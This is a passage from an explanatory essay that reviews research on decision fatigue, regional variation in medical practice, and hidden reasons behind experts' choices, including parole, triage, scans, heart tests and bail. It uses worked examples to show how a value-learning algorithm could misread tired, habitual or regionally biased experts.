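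Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners whose cases came later were more likely to return to prison, by about one point for each place in the queue. They infer that early release prevents reoffending. The same pattern would appear if later prisoners were worse risks in ways that the files did not record, and then some of the extra refusals would have been sound. The researchers calculate that hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole decline in parole. Such differences are therefore unlikely to explain all of the decline, but they could explain part of it.

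Other courts do not necessarily follow the Israeli pattern. Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges by Plonsky and others, in which applicants whose cases were heard earlier in the day were less likely to succeed.

### Telephone nurses at both ends of a shift

Researchers have blamed fatigue when clinicians prescribe more antibiotics and opioids, recommend surgery less often, or rate cases as more urgent. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) object that almost any trend through the day can be explained as fatigue afterwards. Few of these studies had hypotheses fixed in advance, so the researchers had many ways to find a positive result.

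Andersson and colleagues therefore wrote a *registered report*, in which a journal accepts the hypotheses and the analysis plan before the researchers see the data. They studied nurses at 1177, a Swedish telephone service that advises callers on any medical problem. For each call, the nurse rates how soon the patient needs to see someone, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". The researchers developed their tests on 203,100 earlier calls, then ran them on a new set of 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses.

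In the new data, the share of calls that nurses gave the highest rating rose from 14.8% at around eight in the morning to 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Different people call at different hours, partly because ordinary clinics close, and this could explain the trend without fatigue. Andersson and colleagues remark that it would have been easy to present the trend, in good faith, as evidence of fatigue.

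To separate the effects of effort and time of day, they compared nurses on different shifts in the early afternoon, when the shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in an essentially random order. They also compared busy runs of calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. These tests used at most 9,648 calls, a small part of the data.

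The researchers expected tired nurses to choose higher urgency, as the safe option, and to use their *personal default* more often, which is the rating a nurse most often gave to a given type of complaint. They summarised the evidence with a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Effect of being tired (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
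|---|---|---|---|---|
| End against start of shift | Use of personal default | 6,158 | odds × 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| End against start of shift | Urgency | 9,648 | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before against after a break | Use of personal default | 2,779 | odds × 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before against after a break | Urgency | 3,794 | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

All four Bayes factors favour no effect by more than 22 to 1, but they overstate the evidence. A Bayes factor compares "no effect" with a stated range of possible effects, and Andersson and colleagues chose a very wide range. In the comparison of shifts, their prior for the difference in urgency had a standard deviation of 10, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 4. With such a wide prior, almost any small difference counts as strong evidence for no difference. Tired nurses rated calls as slightly more urgent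 in that comparison, by 1.9 standard errors. A prior scaled to effects of about d = 0.2, the size the researchers set out to detect, would have left the two hypotheses about equally well supported.

The intervals are a better guide. They exclude d = 0.2 for urgency and the comparable 50% increase in the odds of using the default, so the Swedish data are compatible only with smaller effects. That target was modest, at half the effect that one of the researchers, Emil Persson, had found with others in an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day.

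The result may not apply to every kind of expert. The nurses follow a computerised support system based on symptoms, which may protect their judgement when they are tired. The researchers did not ask the nurses how tired they felt, and had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, when the nurses may have been doing paperwork. The comparison of shifts covers ordinary daytime work, so it cannot rule out an effect at the end of a night shift.

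### Doctors with many patients at once

Other studies of healthcare have mixed results. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the quantitative tests gave clear evidence of decision fatigue, in diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment. If fatigue had no effect and researchers used the usual 5% threshold honestly, only about 5% of tests should come out positive, so chance alone is a poor explanation for 45%. However, flexible analysis and selective publication could account for much of the excess. A count of positive results also doesn't measure the size of the effects. Maier and colleagues add that the studies defined fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately.

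Mental load at a given moment is easier to measure than fatigue. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, studied the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, over two years. For each doctor, they added up the expected complexity of all the other patients in the doctor's care during the previous 90 minutes. They predicted complexity from information available on arrival, such as the main complaint and vital signs, so the doctor's later decisions could not influence it. Patients arrived and were assigned to doctors almost at random. They also controlled for the time of day and how long the doctor had been on shift, which let them compare the same doctor at busier and quieter moments.

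Doctors ordered more tests when they were busy, but less specific ones. Their first set of orders included 9% more diagnostic tests in the busiest fifth of moments than in the least busy fifth. Orders for the 25 most common tests rose by 19%, while orders for rarer tests fell by 16%. Medication orders, which take less thought, did not change. Doctors were also 28% more likely to admit a similar patient to hospital in the busiest tenth of moments than in the least busy tenth.

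Handel and colleagues interpret this as doctors substituting tests for thought, and they attribute the extra admissions to caution. The patients whom doctors admitted only because of the load were healthier than the usual admissions, and load had no effect on readmissions within 30 days. Still, a doctor with eight other patients may be right to order a standard set of tests instead of thinking about one case for ten minutes. That patient may get more tests than necessary, but the others get the doctor's attention sooner.

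This is a different kind of strain from a long shift. The Israeli judges and the primary care clinicians took a particular action less often as the day went on, whereas the busy emergency doctors tested and admitted more. A learner therefore could not correct for all of this by assuming that strained experts do too little. However, the emergency doctors and the judges both moved towards an easier option.

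### Rational inattention

*Rational inattention* is a theory from economics that explains such moves as a way of saving effort. Thinking a case through improves the decision but costs mental effort, so people weigh one against the other and plan how much to think. The less they learn about the case in front of them, the more they rely on what they expect of a typical case. Andersson and colleagues derived their hypotheses from this theory by treating fatigue as an increase in the cost of information. For a choice among separate options, the best plan leads to

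P(a) ∝ P0(a) exp(u(a)/λ)

where u(a) is the value of option a in this case and λ is the cost of attention. P0(a) is the habitual choice rate, or how often the person picks that option across all cases. When every option has the same habitual rate, P0 cancels and the formula becomes the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. The noisy-rational model therefore describes someone who has no habits.

With two options, the log-odds of scanning are

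log [P0/(1 − P0)] + u/λ

so habit adds a constant that has nothing to do with the present patient. Suppose the doctor in the scan example orders a scan for 20% of all patients with shortness of breath. The habit term is then log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. For the patient with p = 0.2, the scan is worth u = 1. A rested doctor with λ = 1 has log-odds of −0.39 and scans 40% of such patients. If tiredness doubles λ to 2 and the habit stays fixed, the log-odds fall to −0.89 and the scan rate to 29%. In the Boltzmann model, halving β from 1 to 0.5 would instead lower the rate from 73% to 62%.

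| Chance of a clot | Worth of the scan | Habit, rested (λ = 1) | Habit, tired (λ = 2) | No habit, β = 1 | No habit, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | 13% | 16% | 38% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 40% | 29% | 73% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 83% | 53% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 97% | 75% | 99% | 92% |

As the doctor tires, the scan rates move towards 20% in the model with a habit and towards 50% in the model without one. A noisy-rational demonstrator never chooses the worse of two options more often than the better one, but the doctor with a habit does. The scan is the better option for the patient with p = 0.2, yet this doctor usually doesn't order it, even when rested.

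Average rates can hide this kind of fatigue. Suppose a quarter of the doctor's patients have p = 0.2 and the rest have p = 0.05. The rested doctor scans 40% of the first group and 13% of the second, for an average of the habitual 20%. The tired doctor scans 29% and 16%, for an average still between 19% and 20%. Scans go to the wrong patients more often, but a researcher who counted scans by the hour would see almost no change. The same arithmetic weakens one of the Swedish tests, because the doctor's default in this example is not to scan, and doubling λ raises the use of that default only from 80% to 80.5%.

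Keeping P0 fixed is a simplification, but a reasonable one if habits form over months and tiredness varies within a day. In the full theory, people also choose the habitual rate, and adjust it to how much effort attention takes. Scanning everyone in this mix of patients would do slightly more harm than good, since the average scan is worth −0.125. Scanning is therefore worthwhile only if the doctor can tell the patients apart. At λ = 2, telling them apart takes more effort than it is worth, so a doctor who fully adapted would stop scanning altogether.

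The field evidence fits the adaptable version better. If the parole judges had a fixed habit, their approvals should have stayed near the overall rate of 36% as they tired, because the cases came in a roughly random order. Approvals instead fell far below that rate, which the theory can explain only if judges shift towards refusal as thinking takes more effort. In Handel and colleagues' results, use similarly shifted from rare tests to common ones under load. The results for the Swedish nurses fit less well. If a day's work had made paying attention hard enough to change their habits, they should have used their personal defaults noticeably more often by the end of a shift, but they did not.

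A rationally inattentive expert's choice is sensible once the effort of attention is taken into account, so it is not exactly a mistake. But that effort falls on the doctor and doesn't change how much the scan benefits the patient. Engineers who want a machine to learn the doctor's concern for patients would not want it to learn the effects of the doctor's tiredness as well.

### Inferring values from tired experts

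A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 has no term for habit, so it attributes all of the log-odds of scanning to value. It infers that a scan is worth −0.39 to the patient with p = 0.2 from the rested doctor's scan rate of 40%, and −0.89 from the tired doctor's rate of 29%. The true value is 1. The learner therefore concludes that scanning such patients is harmful, and more harmful late in the shift.

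To estimate V, the value of finding a clot, the learner solves −0.39 = 0.2V − 1 for the rested doctor and gets V = 3.1 instead of 10. For the tired doctor it gets V = 0.6. A machine that acted on the first figure would scan only patients whose risk of a clot was above 33%. One that acted on the second would never scan anybody, because finding even a certain clot would be worth less than the scan costs.

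Data from patients at several levels of risk reduces the error but does not remove it. A learner that knows c can again fit a line to the log-odds, which gives V = 4.2 and β = 2.4 for the rested doctor, and V = 2.7 and β = 1.9 for the tired one. Both lines fit perfectly. The learner mistakes the habit for extra reluctance to pay the cost of a scan, so it overestimates the doctor's reliability and underestimates the value of finding a clot.

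The size of fatigue effects is disputed, and the learner's error depends heavily on it. Suppose a doctor without the habit scans 73% of patients with p = 0.2 when rested, and fatigue lowers the log-odds of scanning by as much as it appeared to lower the log-odds of parole. If the parole rate fell from 65% to 5%, the figures Glöckner used, the learner would infer V = −7.8, as if the doctor preferred not to find clots. If it fell from 60% to 30%, as in the newer parole data, the learner would infer V = 3.7. The largest increase in default choices that the Swedish interval allows for the end of a shift would give V = 9.1, an error that many applications could tolerate. The same range of outcomes is possible when people rate AI outputs at the end of a long session.

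If fatigue does change choices, a learner can make use of its variation, provided that the records include the time and the workload. In the scan example, suppose the learner knows that c = 1 and assumes that the doctor's values and habits stay the same throughout the shift. The slope of the log-odds against risk is 10 for the rested doctor and 5 for the tired one, so λ must have halved. The intercept rises from −2.39 to −1.89, because a lower λ shrinks the influence of the scan's cost but leaves the habit term alone. From these four numbers, the learner can work out that λ is 1 for the rested doctor and 0.5 for the tired one, that the habitual scan rate is 20%, and that the true V is 10. The calculation fails if the patients also change with the hour in ways that the records miss, as the Swedish callers probably did.

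## Regional differences in expert practice

*Practice variation* occurs when doctors in different regions treat similar patients differently, and it can last for decades. Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973) brought the problem to wide attention in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*. Using health records for the whole population of Vermont, they found large differences in services and spending between neighbouring communities. Rates of tonsil removal differed tenfold between towns, according to *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (Molitor, 2016). Wennberg and Gittelsohn took such differences as a sign that doctors were unsure how well the treatments worked.

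The differences between cities are also large. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2016) reports that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, spent $14,423 per enrollee in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis in 2010, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients in high-use areas do not generally have better outcomes.

A regional difference contradicts the noisy-rational model only if the patients, benefits and costs are the same across regions. Economists have tried to check this by following people who move between regions.

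### What patients bring with them

If doctors and hospitals caused the whole gap in care use between Miami and Minneapolis, a patient who moved from one to the other would immediately start using as much care as the new neighbours, whereas the move would change nothing if patients' own health and wishes caused the gap. Finkelstein and colleagues followed 497,097 Medicare patients who moved once between 1998 and 2008 and about two million who did not move. They divided the country into 306 hospital regions and removed the effect of local prices.

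In the year of the move, patients' use of care shifted by about half of the gap between the two regions. It then stayed level for up to nine years. The full model attributes 47% of the difference between high-use and low-use regions to patients, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 52%. The share depends heavily on the type of care:

| Type of care | Share of the regional gap due to patients |
|---|---|
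| Emergency room visits | 71% |
| Preventive care | 61% |
| Seeing a primary care doctor | 45% |
| Imaging tests | 14% |
| Diagnostic tests | 9% |

Patients decide whether to go to an emergency room, but a doctor usually decides whether to order a scan. The relevant figure for scans is therefore 14%, and patients' wishes can explain very little of a regional difference in scanning.

The patient share also combines patients' preferences with their health. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that differences in health could account for about a quarter of the regional variation in total use, which leaves roughly another quarter for preferences and unrecorded illness. They first corrected the records, because doctors in high-use regions look for more conditions and so record more of them. This difference in recording accounted for about half of the regional variation in recorded health.

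The method may exaggerate the effect of place if patients whose health suddenly worsens move to areas with more intensive care, although the steady level of use after a move shows little sign of this. Older people may also have picked up their habits decades earlier from doctors in a high-use region, and the study would count those habits as the patients' own.

### Doctors and their surroundings

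The part of the gap that stays behind when patients move reflects the effects of their doctors, but also of local hospitals, equipment and customs. Molitor separated doctors from their surroundings by following 19,945 cardiologists who treated Medicare patients for heart attacks between 1998 and 2012, 3,089 of whom moved to another region. Molitor measured how often their patients had cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries of the heart, within two days of admission. On average 43% of patients had it, and rates across the middle half of regions spanned ten percentage points.

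Before moving, the cardiologists practised like their colleagues, whether they were heading for a more or a less aggressive region. After the move, their rates immediately changed by two-thirds of the difference between the regions and did not change further. Doctors late in their careers adapted as much as younger ones. According to the Molitor abstract, the environment explains 60% to 80% of the regional disparities.

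The likeliest explanation for this pattern is that newcomers fit in with how their colleagues and hospitals already work, though differences in the staffing or opening hours of catheterisation laboratories could also explain it. A change of values seems unlikely, since moving to another city should not alter how much a cardiologist cares about patients' lives. Gradual learning from local results does not fit either, because the doctors would have kept adjusting as they saw more patients. Nor does a shortage of equipment, since 89% of the patients were in hospitals with a catheterisation laboratory, and restricting the analysis to them barely changed the result.

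Cardiologists may be unusual in this respect. *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization* (Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) used moves by patients and by physicians of all specialties to separate the sources of regional differences in total care. Patients again accounted for about half of the differences, physicians for at least a third, and the practice environment, which includes hospital capacity, ownership and local norms, for less than 15%. Physicians who moved changed the amount of care they gave per patient by only about 40% of the gap between their old and new regions, so they mostly kept their earlier practice style.

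For cardiology alone, Badinski and colleagues agree with Molitor that the environment matters more than the individual doctor. They suggest that facilities such as catheterisation laboratories may be the reason, but Molitor's hospital comparison weakens that explanation. Differences in style between physicians of the same specialty make up about three-fifths of the physician share, or about 20% of the total regional gap. The other two-fifths arises because some regions have more specialists, who treat more intensively than primary care doctors.

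### Beliefs that the evidence does not support

Differences in how doctors practise are not necessarily mistakes. To find out whether they were, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, sent written cases to US doctors and received usable answers from 598 cardiologists and 967 primary care physicians. All the doctors in a specialty judged the same patients, so hidden differences between patients could not explain the differences in the doctors' answers.

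One case described a 75-year-old with the most severe class of heart failure, already on full medication. Guidelines advised against implanting a defibrillator in such patients because, on average, the risks outweigh the benefits. Yet 62% of the cardiologists would have recommended one at least most of the time. Cutler and colleagues called doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended intensive treatment beyond the guidelines, and "comforters" if they would usually discuss palliative care with the sickest patients. In the main sample, 24% were cowboys and 37% were comforters.

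Across 74 regions, the shares of doctors who were cowboys or comforters, together with how often doctors scheduled follow-up visits, explained 62% of the variation in spending on patients in their last two years of life. A separate survey asked Medicare patients whether they would want unneeded tests, a respirator or drugs for comfort. The patients' answers alone explained 20% of the variation, and adding them to the doctors' answers raised the share explained only from 62% to 66%.

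This comparison probably understates the role of patients. Each region had about 20 patient respondents on average, many of whom had never faced the situations in the questions, and errors in measuring their wishes would weaken the measured link between those wishes and spending. The economist Louise Sheiner has objected that doctors in unhealthy areas might recommend more care because they have their usual patients in mind. Cutler and colleagues reply that doctors in the poorest regions were, if anything, slightly less likely to recommend an early follow-up visit.

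Cutler and colleagues also had to infer that doctors' beliefs differed. They asked about payment, type of practice, fear of lawsuits and pressure from colleagues. These explained at most 16% of the variation between doctors, and they interpreted the rest as differing beliefs about how well treatments work. But a doctor might recommend intensive care because of an exaggerated view of its benefits, or because a few more weeks of life seem worth almost any burden. The first explanation is more likely in the defibrillator case, since even a doctor who puts survival above everything has little reason to choose a device whose risks outweigh its benefits. Either explanation fits the other recommendations in the survey, and a value-learning algorithm would face the same ambiguity.

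Cutler and colleagues estimate that spending at the end of life would fall by 35% if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and all follow-up visits met the guidelines. Spending after heart attacks would fall by 12%, and total Medicare spending by up to 12%. They call the calculation conjectural. These percentages are shares of spending, so they cannot be compared with the shares of regional variation from the studies of movers.

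### Skill, threshold and local specialisation

Doctors in different regions can practice differently without any of them being wrong. Chandra and Staiger, cited by Cutler and colleagues, found that heart attack patients benefit more from invasive procedures in regions that perform more of them. If the doctors in a region are especially good at a procedure, they should use it on more patients, including some who would do better with drugs if they were treated elsewhere. Finkelstein and colleagues add that places with sicker populations may sensibly build more hospitals and attract more specialists.

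Cutler and colleagues checked whether greater skill could justify the cowboys' enthusiasm for treatment. Among 560,392 heart attack patients, those in regions with more cowboys were no more likely to survive the year. They were also no more likely to receive a stent on the day of admission, when clinical trials show the most benefit. Specialisation therefore does not seem to explain these doctors' enthusiasm, though it may explain some differences in heart surgery.

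Skill in diagnosis affects choices differently from skill in treatment. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research describes a study by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, who analysed more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia. They compared radiologists' rates of pneumonia diagnosis with the number of cases the radiologists missed. Skill, which they defined as diagnostic accuracy, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

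The comparison works because a radiologist who differs only in having a lower threshold, and so needs less evidence to diagnose pneumonia, should diagnose more patients and miss fewer cases, whereas a less accurate radiologist can diagnose more and also miss more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and two radiologists both regard a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Each should then diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 10%. Sick and healthy patients' X-rays look three standard deviations apart to the more skilled radiologist, but only one and a half to the less skilled one.

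| Radiologist | Badness of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Patients diagnosed | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled | 9 | 153 | 7 |
| Less skilled | 9 | 281 | 23 |
| More skilled, more afraid of misses | 67 | 281 | 1 or 2 |

The first two radiologists have the same values, and each makes the best use of what they can see. If a learner is given only the number of patients the second radiologist diagnosed, and models them as being as skilled as the first, it will infer that a miss is 67 times as bad as a false alarm. A machine trained on that ratio would diagnose pneumonia whenever the probability was at least 1.5%. Counting the missed cases would reveal the mistake, but hospitals often cannot do this.

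Scans raise the same problem. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* separates differences in doctors' imaging rates into two parts: how much their patients stand to benefit, and how inclined the doctors are to test any given patient. It considers both the scan rate and the *yield*, which is how often the scans find something.

### Two regions and three explanations

Suppose doctors in region A scan 80% of patients with p = 0.2, and doctors in region B scan 40% of identical patients. The learner is given c = 1 and β = 1, so the log-odds of scanning equal 0.2V − 1, where V is the value doctors place on finding a clot. The log-odds are 1.39 in region A and −0.41 in region B, which gives V = 11.9 for region A and V = 3.0 for region B. The learner infers that doctors in region A value finding a clot four times as much as doctors in region B do.

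The same two scan rates are equally compatible with doctors who all have V = 10. They might disagree about the risk, or scanning might be easier in one region than in the other:

| What differs between the regions | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of finding a clot (V) | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| Risk the doctors believe in, with V = 10 | 24% | 6% |
| Cost of a scan (c), with V = 10 and p = 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

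How a machine should treat a regional difference depends on what explains it. If region B has one old scanner and a long queue, its doctors are correct to scan less, and a machine should copy the difference. If they underestimate the risk, a machine that copies them will miss clots. If doctors in the two regions have different values, engineers have to decide whose values the machine should follow, and more data will not settle that.

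Records of patients at several levels of risk can help to identify a difference in cost. If doctors are equally reliable, a higher cost lowers the log-odds of a scan by the same amount for every patient, whereas a lower V lowers them more for high-risk patients. As with anchoring, such records do not separate value from belief if the doctors in region B underestimate every risk in the same proportion. They also do not show which region is mistaken. The example assumes a shared value of 10, but a shared value of 3.0 fits just as well if doctors in region B judge the risk correctly and those in region A act as if it were 80%. In general, different combinations of values and biases can produce the same behaviour.

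Pooling the records hides the disagreement between regions. With equal numbers of patients from each region, the overall scan rate is 60% and the learner infers V = 7.0. It predicts that 60% of such patients will get a scan, which is wrong for both regions. The estimate also depends on each region's share of the data. It rises to 9.2 if three-quarters of the patients come from region A, and falls to 5.0 if three-quarters come from region B. A machine using these estimates would scan patients above a risk of 11% in the first case and 20% in the second, although no doctor's values have changed.

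Recording practices can disguise the difference further. If doctors in region A, who scan more, also look harder for risk factors, a patient with a true risk of 20% may appear in their records with a risk of 30%. The learner then infers V = 8.0 for region A instead of 11.9, which narrows the apparent gap between the regions.

Doctors who move between regions would give the learner a useful warning. Suppose a doctor moves from region B to region A and, like Molitor's cardiologists, adapts by two-thirds of the difference between the regions. The doctor's scan rate rises from 40% to 67%, and a learner that fits each year separately infers that V has jumped from 3.0 to 8.5. Such a large jump is a good reason to suspect that the estimate reflects more than the doctor's values.

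### Errors that colleagues share

If all the doctors in region B underestimate the risk, records from more of them will not correct the estimate of V, because the additional doctors also scan about 40% of these patients.

More generally, a doctor's error has one part that everyone in the region shares and another that is the doctor's own. Averaging n doctors from the same region leaves an error with variance

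σ²(shared) + σ²(own)/n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not change. If ρ is the shared part's fraction of the total variance, n doctors from one region provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent doctors. This number can never exceed 1/ρ.

The survey by Cutler and colleagues gives some idea of the size of ρ. They reassigned the doctors to regions at random 1,000 times and found that the real regions differed more than chance would explain. The share of cowboys had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between regions, while chance alone would give about 12 points with about 13 doctors per region. A rough calculation from these figures puts ρ at about 0.05, so region explains only a small part of the variation in who is a cowboy.

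Even this weak clustering limits how much information additional doctors from the same region can provide. If errors about scans clustered to the same degree, 100 doctors from one region would provide about as much information as 17 independent doctors, and 1,000 would provide less than 20 independent doctors would. Two doctors from each of 50 regions would be equivalent to about 95 independent doctors. Clustering may also be stronger for decisions that doctors' colleagues can see. The cardiologists in Molitor's study adopted most of the local practice on arrival, and 38% of the doctors in the main survey sample said that they had at least sometimes intervened because a colleague expected it.

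Sampling more regions removes regional errors only if the regions err in different directions. In a national sample of cardiologists, 62% would usually have recommended a defibrillator against the guidelines, so a learner trained on records from every region in the country would still have learned to recommend it.

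## Telling an expert's error from an unseen reason

When an expert's decision differs from the one an analyst's model says is best, either the expert or the model may be wrong. A doctor who doesn't test a patient may have misjudged the risk, or may have noticed something during the examination that wasn't recorded. The doctor may also be responding to financial incentives, or pursuing an aim that the analyst left out. A learner will discard good judgement if it treats every such difference as an error, and will mistake biases for values if it never does.

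### Reasons missing from the record

Suppose that, based on the records, a group of patients in the scan example has p = 0.2, but the doctor can also see whether one leg is swollen, which is a sign of a clot. Half the patients have a swollen leg and a risk of 35%, and the other half have a risk of 5%. With V = 10 and c = 1, a scan is worth 2.5 for a patient with a swollen leg and −0.5 for one without, so a doctor who makes no mistakes scans exactly half the group. The anchored doctor from the earlier example, who acts as if everyone's risk were 10%, also scans half.

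| Doctor | Patients scanned | Clots among those scanned | Clots among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices swollen legs and makes no mistakes | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| Anchored, and does not notice the legs | 50% | 20% | 20% |

A learner that has only the recorded risk and the choices gets the same data from both doctors. If it assumes β = 1, it infers V = 5 for both.

Choices that look random raise the same problem. The noisy-rational doctor with β = 1 fails to scan 27% of patients with p = 0.2. If these omissions are errors, each loses one unit of value, for an average loss of 0.27 units per patient. On the economists' reading of the model, however, the doctor had a private reason each time, and there are no errors to correct. According to a formula in Kang's lecture note, the average value of an option when the person chooses it, including private reasons, is its recorded value minus the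 logarithm of its probability. This average is 1.31 for both scanning (1 + 0.31) and not scanning (0 + 1.31).

Incentives can shift choices too. If the hospital pays the doctor a fee worth half a unit for each scan, scanning becomes worthwhile for the doctor above a risk of 5% instead of 10%. A learner that doesn't know about the fee infers V = 12.5 from the patients with p = 0.2. The doctor has judged the risk correctly, but engineers would not want a machine to learn the doctor's interest in the fee.

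Other aims are harder to list. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that judges deciding whether to jail someone often weigh more than the risk of reoffending. Researchers therefore like to study decisions, such as bail, where the law limits the permitted aims.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

An analyst could use outcomes to distinguish the two doctors in the table, because the doctor who notices swollen legs finds clots in 35% of scans and the anchored doctor in only 20%. But hospitals learn scan results only for patients who are scanned, and courts learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the expert's decision determines which outcomes the analyst can observe.

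An unseen reason can make a good doctor look negligent. A statistical model trained on the first doctor's scans would estimate a 35% risk for all patients with this kind of record, including those without scans, whose real risk is 5%. The doctor would then appear to have ignored half of the patients in danger.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found a distortion of this kind in emergency tests for heart attacks. Among the patients they held back to check their model, 266 tests were positive. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied another 2,738 positives among the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, which the researchers thought implausible. The model's data did not include electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors use. Where ECGs were available, adding them lowered the predicted risk for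 97.5% of patients, including all the highest-risk untested ones.

The problem is easier when chance determines who makes each decision. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, so that each judge receives similar cases. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear for trial. Nobody knows what the ten detainees would have done, so if all 100 had been released, between 18 and 28 would have failed to appear. A strict judge releases 60 of another 100, and nine fail to appear. Since the two groups are similar, between 9 and 19 of the strict judge's 40 detainees would also have failed to appear, a rate of 22.5% to 47.5%. Without the lenient judge's cases, the rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

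According to *Man and machine*, Kleinberg and others (2018) used differences in judges' leniency to fill in the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. They simulated outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

### Tests for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer analysed 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital from 2010 to 2015. Doctors who suspect a blocked coronary artery can order a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or catheterisation, which lets a cardiologist find the blockage and open it with a metal tube called a stent. Doctors ordered at least one of these tests after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients later had a stent or open-heart surgery.

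In terms of the scan example, the researchers' model of a doctor is roughly this: order the test if

p′V > c − g

where p′ is the risk the doctor believes in and g is the doctor's private gain from testing, such as a fee. A private gain makes doctors test some patients whose risk is too low, but it cannot make them skip patients whose risk is high. Misjudged risk can cause both errors at once. The researchers therefore looked for both in the same hospital.

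They trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 characteristics available at the start of the visit. They used the model only to sort patients into risk groups, and judged from later outcomes whether the doctors had been wrong about a group. A poor model could cause them to miss errors, but it could not make a group's outcomes look worse than they were.

To look for unnecessary tests, the researchers calculated the cost of testing per year of life saved. The average was $89,714, within the commonly used limit of $150,000, but it was $1,352,466 among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk. Of all tests, 62% exceeded the limit. Information that only the doctors had is a weak explanation for these tests, because the doctors had already used it to choose whom to test, and the tests still found little. Better explanations are that doctors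 are paid for testing or that they value a year of life at more than $150,000.

The researchers looked for missed tests among the patients doctors hadn't tested. Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the group with the highest predicted risk. Of the untested patients in that group, 15.6% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when this rate is above 2%.

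Doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients with recorded signs of frailty. They then removed everyone who had received an ECG, since doctors order this cheap, harmless test on even slight suspicion of heart trouble. In the top quarter of the predicted risk range, the rate of serious events fell from 7.5% to 4.3%. The fall suggests that doctors had information the model lacked, but the rate was still twice the guideline threshold.

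The researchers also used a natural experiment. Staff on some shifts sent more patients for tests than staff on others, and patients could not choose their shift. On average, more testing had no clear effect on health. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a reduction of about a third.

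That effect looks too large for testing alone. On a Monday evening, for example, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients and the lowest-testing shifts tested 16.8%. If only the tests mattered, most of the extra ones would have had to save a life. Another of the researchers' estimates shows a wider gap in testing between shifts, which makes the effect less extreme. But shifts that tested more may also have given better care in other ways. The researchers reply that better care in general should also have helped lower-risk patients, who did no better on those shifts.

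They repeated the analysis of outcomes, without the natural experiment, in a national sample of Medicare patients:

| | Hospital | Medicare sample |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 246,265 | 4,425,247 |
| Visits followed by a test | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Unnecessary tests, as a share of tests done | 62% | 53% |
| Missed tests, compared with the number of tests done | 16% to 99.5% | at least 18% |

The range for missed tests in the hospital is wide because it depends on which patients would benefit. The low figure includes only the group with a proven reduction in deaths, while the high figure is based on the assumption that tests would help untested patients as much as they helped tested patients with the same predicted risk. Unnecessary and missed tests together amount to 2% to 5% of all visits. In most visits, the decision not to test is easy and correct, so a learner could predict nearly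 all of the doctors' decisions and still learn little about how they handle the difficult ones.

A doctor whose decisions were very noisy would also test some low-risk patients and miss some high-risk ones. The evidence for bias comes from the pattern of the errors. The statistical model that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, whereas predicting the test results required 224. The larger model's extra information helped predict which tests would find a blockage, but not which patients doctors would test. Doctors also tested too many patients with chest pain, the symptom most typical of a heart attack. Noise unrelated to the patient would have weakened the influence of every variable, instead of leaving some with about the right weight and others with none.

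### Bail decisions

The $150,000 cost limit is an outside value judgement that the doctors may not share. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that allows each decision-maker to have different values. It applies the test to New York City judges, who are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court when they decide on release before trial.

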